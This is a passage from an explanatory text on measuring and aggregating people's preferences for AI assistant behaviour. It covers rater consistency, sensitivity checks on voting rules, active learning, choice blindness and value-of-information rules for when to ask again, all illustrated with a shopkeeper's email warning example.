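A developer can set aside some questions before making the estimate and ask each one twice. If a rater with an error rate of 8% gives the same answer both times, the chance that both answers are errors is below 1%, so a perfect model should match about 99% of these answers. But most of these matching answers will come from easy questions, so the developer should report the results for close calls separately.

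Accuracy alone can miss serious damage to the data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the comparisons in a dataset before training reward models on it. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, because random reversals weaken a preference long before they overturn it. If 90% of people prefer reply A and 30% of the records are reversed, 66% of the records still favour A. The developer should therefore also check the model's confidence against a small set of carefully collected answers. Where the model predicts that 90% of people will choose A, about 90% should do so.

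The developer can also test its estimate against behaviour, as long as it writes down its prediction before looking at the logs. If it estimates that 55% of shopkeepers want the warnings, it can predict how many will leave them on when they have a switch. An estimate that predicts survey answers well may still predict behaviour poorly. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys made the models better at predicting attitudes but not at predicting choices in economic games played for real money. The average error in the games was 0.29 when the models had the interviews and surveys and 0.27 when they had only demographic facts, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

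The developer should repeat these tests within groups. A model that matches 92% of answers overall may match 95% for a majority of four-fifths and only 80% for everyone else. Groups can also differ in how they rate the same material. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that men rated AI replies as 18% less toxic than women did, in a study of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The developer should also measure the flip rate separately for each group, because a low match rate may only mean that the group's answers are less consistent.

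*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three models on posts that raters disagreed about, mostly over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. The models matched the majority about 70% of the time. But with three raters per post, copying a random rater would match the majority 67% of the time, so this figure alone is weak evidence of a bias towards the majority. It would be more worrying if the same people were in the minority on post after post. The dataset has no demographic information, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the disagreements came from cultural background or individual interpretation.

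### Recomputing the decision

Even if an estimate passes all these tests, the decision based on it may depend on an arbitrary choice of method. A sensitivity check recomputes the decision with other reasonable filters, voting rules and weights on behaviour, and shows which of them reverse it.

Suppose 200 raters rank the shopkeeper's three emails. As before, 55% rank A (with the warning) first, B (without it) second and C (with another false claim) third, while 45% rank B first, C second and A third. In a separate trial, 40% of shopkeepers leave the warnings on when they can turn them off. The developer's main analysis keeps all the raters, compares A and B by majority, and ignores the trial.

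| Change to the main analysis | Result for A | Result for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 45% | A |
| Drop 10 raters who fail undisputed questions and flip half of their answers | 55% | 45% | A |
| Drop all 60 raters with a flip rate above 15% | 47% | 53% | B |
| Use the Borda count | 1.10 points | 1.45 points | B |
| Use the Borda count without reply C | 0.55 points | 0.45 points | A |
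| Give the trial a weight of 25% | 51% | 49% | A |
| Give the trial a weight of 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | B |

The decision changes when behaviour gets a weight of (55 − 50) / (55 − 40), or one third. Reporting this figure lets readers apply their own view of how much behaviour should count. The developer should also report the sampling error, which is 3.5 percentage points here, so A's lead is uncertain even without any of these changes.

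The strict filter reverses the result because 44 of the 60 raters it removes prefer A. Those raters may be careless or may find the question close. Any such cut-off is partly arbitrary, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that their measure of inconsistency varied continuously, with no gap between good raters and bad ones.

Changes can also matter in combination. With three filters and three weights, A wins a majority in four of the nine combinations. This doesn't mean that A has a 44% chance of being right, because listing more filters could change the count. The developer should choose its main analysis before seeing the results and use the check to find out what to investigate. Here, it should ask why most shopkeepers turned the warnings off.

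Ali and colleagues show how much such choices can affect a trained model. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a two-point version of the same ratings. Part of the first difference may come from having more data, because each reply had about three raters and a majority vote combines their ratings into one. Lower toxicity also doesn't show which method represented the raters best.

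### Questioning people whose words and choices conflict

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that compares people's choices with their reasons and questions them when the two conflict. The researchers tested it on a 2020 survey of 1,376 people about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Each participant divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 explained at least one choice. Annotators had labelled the values in these explanations, and the researchers used five common ones, including cost-effectiveness, protecting nature and self-determination.

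The system starts from a table of the values that each policy serves. Suppose a person gives 60 points to energy storage, which serves cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination, and 40 to large-scale generation, which serves only the first two. From the choices alone, cost-effectiveness and nature score 100 each, and self-determination scores 60. But if the person's only reason for choosing storage is that residents should decide for themselves, one of the paper's methods assumes that cost-effectiveness and nature played no part in that choice. Their scores then fall to 40, and self-determination ranks highest.

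Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged. On those 122, a combination of methods that gave priority to explanations matched their judgments 2.64 times as well as choices alone. But choices alone were a weak baseline, because the starting table linked cost-effectiveness to every policy, so it ranked first for everybody. Explanations alone did almost as well as the combination. Nobody asked the participants whether the estimates were right.

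The system picks the people whose choices imply a ranking most different from the one their explanations imply. It would then ask them whether it had interpreted their explanations correctly. Liscio and colleagues only simulated this step, using the annotators' labels in place of participants' replies. They used the labels to train a language model to recognise values in the remaining explanations. Picking people this way worked no better than picking them at random.

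One likely reason is that the system tended to pick people who had written very little. Their explanations left most values tied, and a ranking full of ties is far from almost any ranking based on choices. A developer using this approach should first exclude people who gave too few reasons. The system could then question people such as a shopkeeper who writes that honesty matters most but keeps the false claim every time.

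### Choosing the next question

A developer can also choose questions by how much it expects to learn from them. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply a standard formula for this to language models:

expected information = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the preference)

Here H is again entropy, but of a yes-or-no answer. It is 0 bits if the answer is certain and 1 bit if yes and no are equally likely. Suppose a rater is as likely to put candour first as not.

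| Question | Says yes if candour comes first | Says yes otherwise | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant point out a false "last chance" claim? | 90% | 20% | 0.40 bits |
| Should the assistant spell words correctly? | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Should the warning appear in blue? | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The answer about the colour is the hardest to predict, but it gives no information about candour. In the game of 20 Questions, models that chose questions by this formula had a success rate 37 percentage points higher on average than models only told to ask questions. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) uses the same quantity to estimate a whole group's preferences, and shows in theory that its search for good questions is more efficient than random search.

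Moral preferences are less suited to this approach, known as active learning. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons and compared two active methods with random questions. The better active method stayed ahead when people made more errors on close calls. It lost most of its advantage when people weighed considerations differently from question to question, or reasoned in a way the model couldn't represent.

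When people changed their minds after 20 or 30 comparisons and each option had ten features, both active learning methods often did no better than random questions afterwards, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their questions based on answers that no longer applied. With five features, the better method usually recovered within 20 questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving older answers less weight, but this requires the developer to know in advance that people are likely to change their minds.

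These were simulations, so they don't show how often real people would cause such failures. Mixing random questions with the ones active learning chooses is a sensible precaution. The random questions also give a fairer measure of accuracy, because active learning tends to choose comparisons that are hard to predict.

### Whether showing people their contradictions helps

A developer that finds a contradiction can show it to the person and ask what they really think. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Many people revised choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) confronted 596 students with inconsistencies in their hypothetical retirement investments. They report that the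 students' reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all of the rules tested.

Greater consistency isn't proof of greater accuracy, though. People may change an answer because they have noticed a mistake, or because they think the researchers expect them to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching".

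Experiments on choice blindness show that a record of someone's earlier answer can easily influence what they say. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them a photo of the face they had rejected. People failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

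Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found the same effect with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two of the statements. When people read their answers aloud, they noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, but 69% of people accepted at least one. Many argued for the opposite of their original answer. People noticed reversals more often when their opinions were stronger, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

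In Wu's experiment, 50 raters compared AI replies and explained their choices. For a fifth of the choices, the page showed the rejected reply as the one they had picked, and raters objected to only 9% of these swaps. But the page didn't show the two replies side by side, and some raters gave reasons that fitted their original choice. These raters may have had a preference and trusted the page to show it correctly.

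Other studies also suggest that people who accept a false record of their answers sometimes do have an opinion. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered Swedish voters' answers about political issues, and the voters noticed at most 22% of the changes. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. Unlike the Swedish voters, they also didn't change their voting intentions.

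A false record of people's answers can affect what they say later. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered some of the participants' answers. When participants didn't notice, 68% of the altered answers moved towards the false version in a later memory questionnaire. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. This is a risk for any system that tells people how it has interpreted their words. If it misreads a shopkeeper's comment and asks for confirmation, the shopkeeper may adopt the mistake.

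The developer should therefore ask the original question again before showing any earlier answer. It can then show the two conflicting answers in random order, say that the record may be wrong, and allow people to stand by both. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of the false answers in one experiment and 41% in another, where the procedure was less like a magic trick. The paper suggests that a faulty record seemed more plausible there, so a warning about errors may help. A randomly chosen group should reconsider its answers without seeing any contradiction, so that the developer can separate the effect of seeing one from the effect of thinking again.

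### When to act, ask again or leave the matter open

More questions are worthwhile only if the answers could improve the decision by more than they cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, express this as

net value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now − cost of asking

Suppose the developer is 55% sure that including the warning is the better default, and the wrong default would do $50,000 of harm. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.45 × $50,000, or $22,500. A follow-up study that identifies the better default 90% of the time would reduce the expected loss to $5,000, so it would be worth up to $17,500. If the developer could correct a mistake after $2,000 of harm, the study would be worth at most $700.

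If the developer were 95% sure that including the warning was the better default, the same study would have no value, because even a result against the warning would leave it 68% likely to be better and the developer would still include it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that a question has no positive information value if the answer can't change the system's beliefs, what it may do or how good its options are.

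Dong and colleagues tested their rule with language models that could either ask a user questions or act. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues also let users correct the assistant after it had acted. When corrections took little effort, asking first often brought no benefit by their method's estimate. Another language model simulated their users, so real people may be less willing to make corrections.

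Developers can usually judge how serious a mistake would be and how easily they could undo it, even though they rarely know the harm in dollars.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm if wrong** | Act, and watch for complaints | Ask if a cheap question could change the decision |
| **Serious harm if wrong** | Run a small trial, and ask again before extending it | Ask again, and wait until the decision survives the sensitivity check |

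Sometimes asking again won't help, because reliable people hold different values or because the result depends on which of several defensible voting rules the developer uses. The developer can then let each user choose, but it still has to set a default and should say that the evidence didn't determine that default.

The warning in the shopkeeper's email is easy to remove, and an unwanted one does shopkeepers little harm. So the developer could reasonably include it by default, with a switch to turn it off, even though the result is fragile. Removing it for everyone calls for more caution, because the customers who would be misled don't use the assistant and can't correct it. The developer should ask them first.
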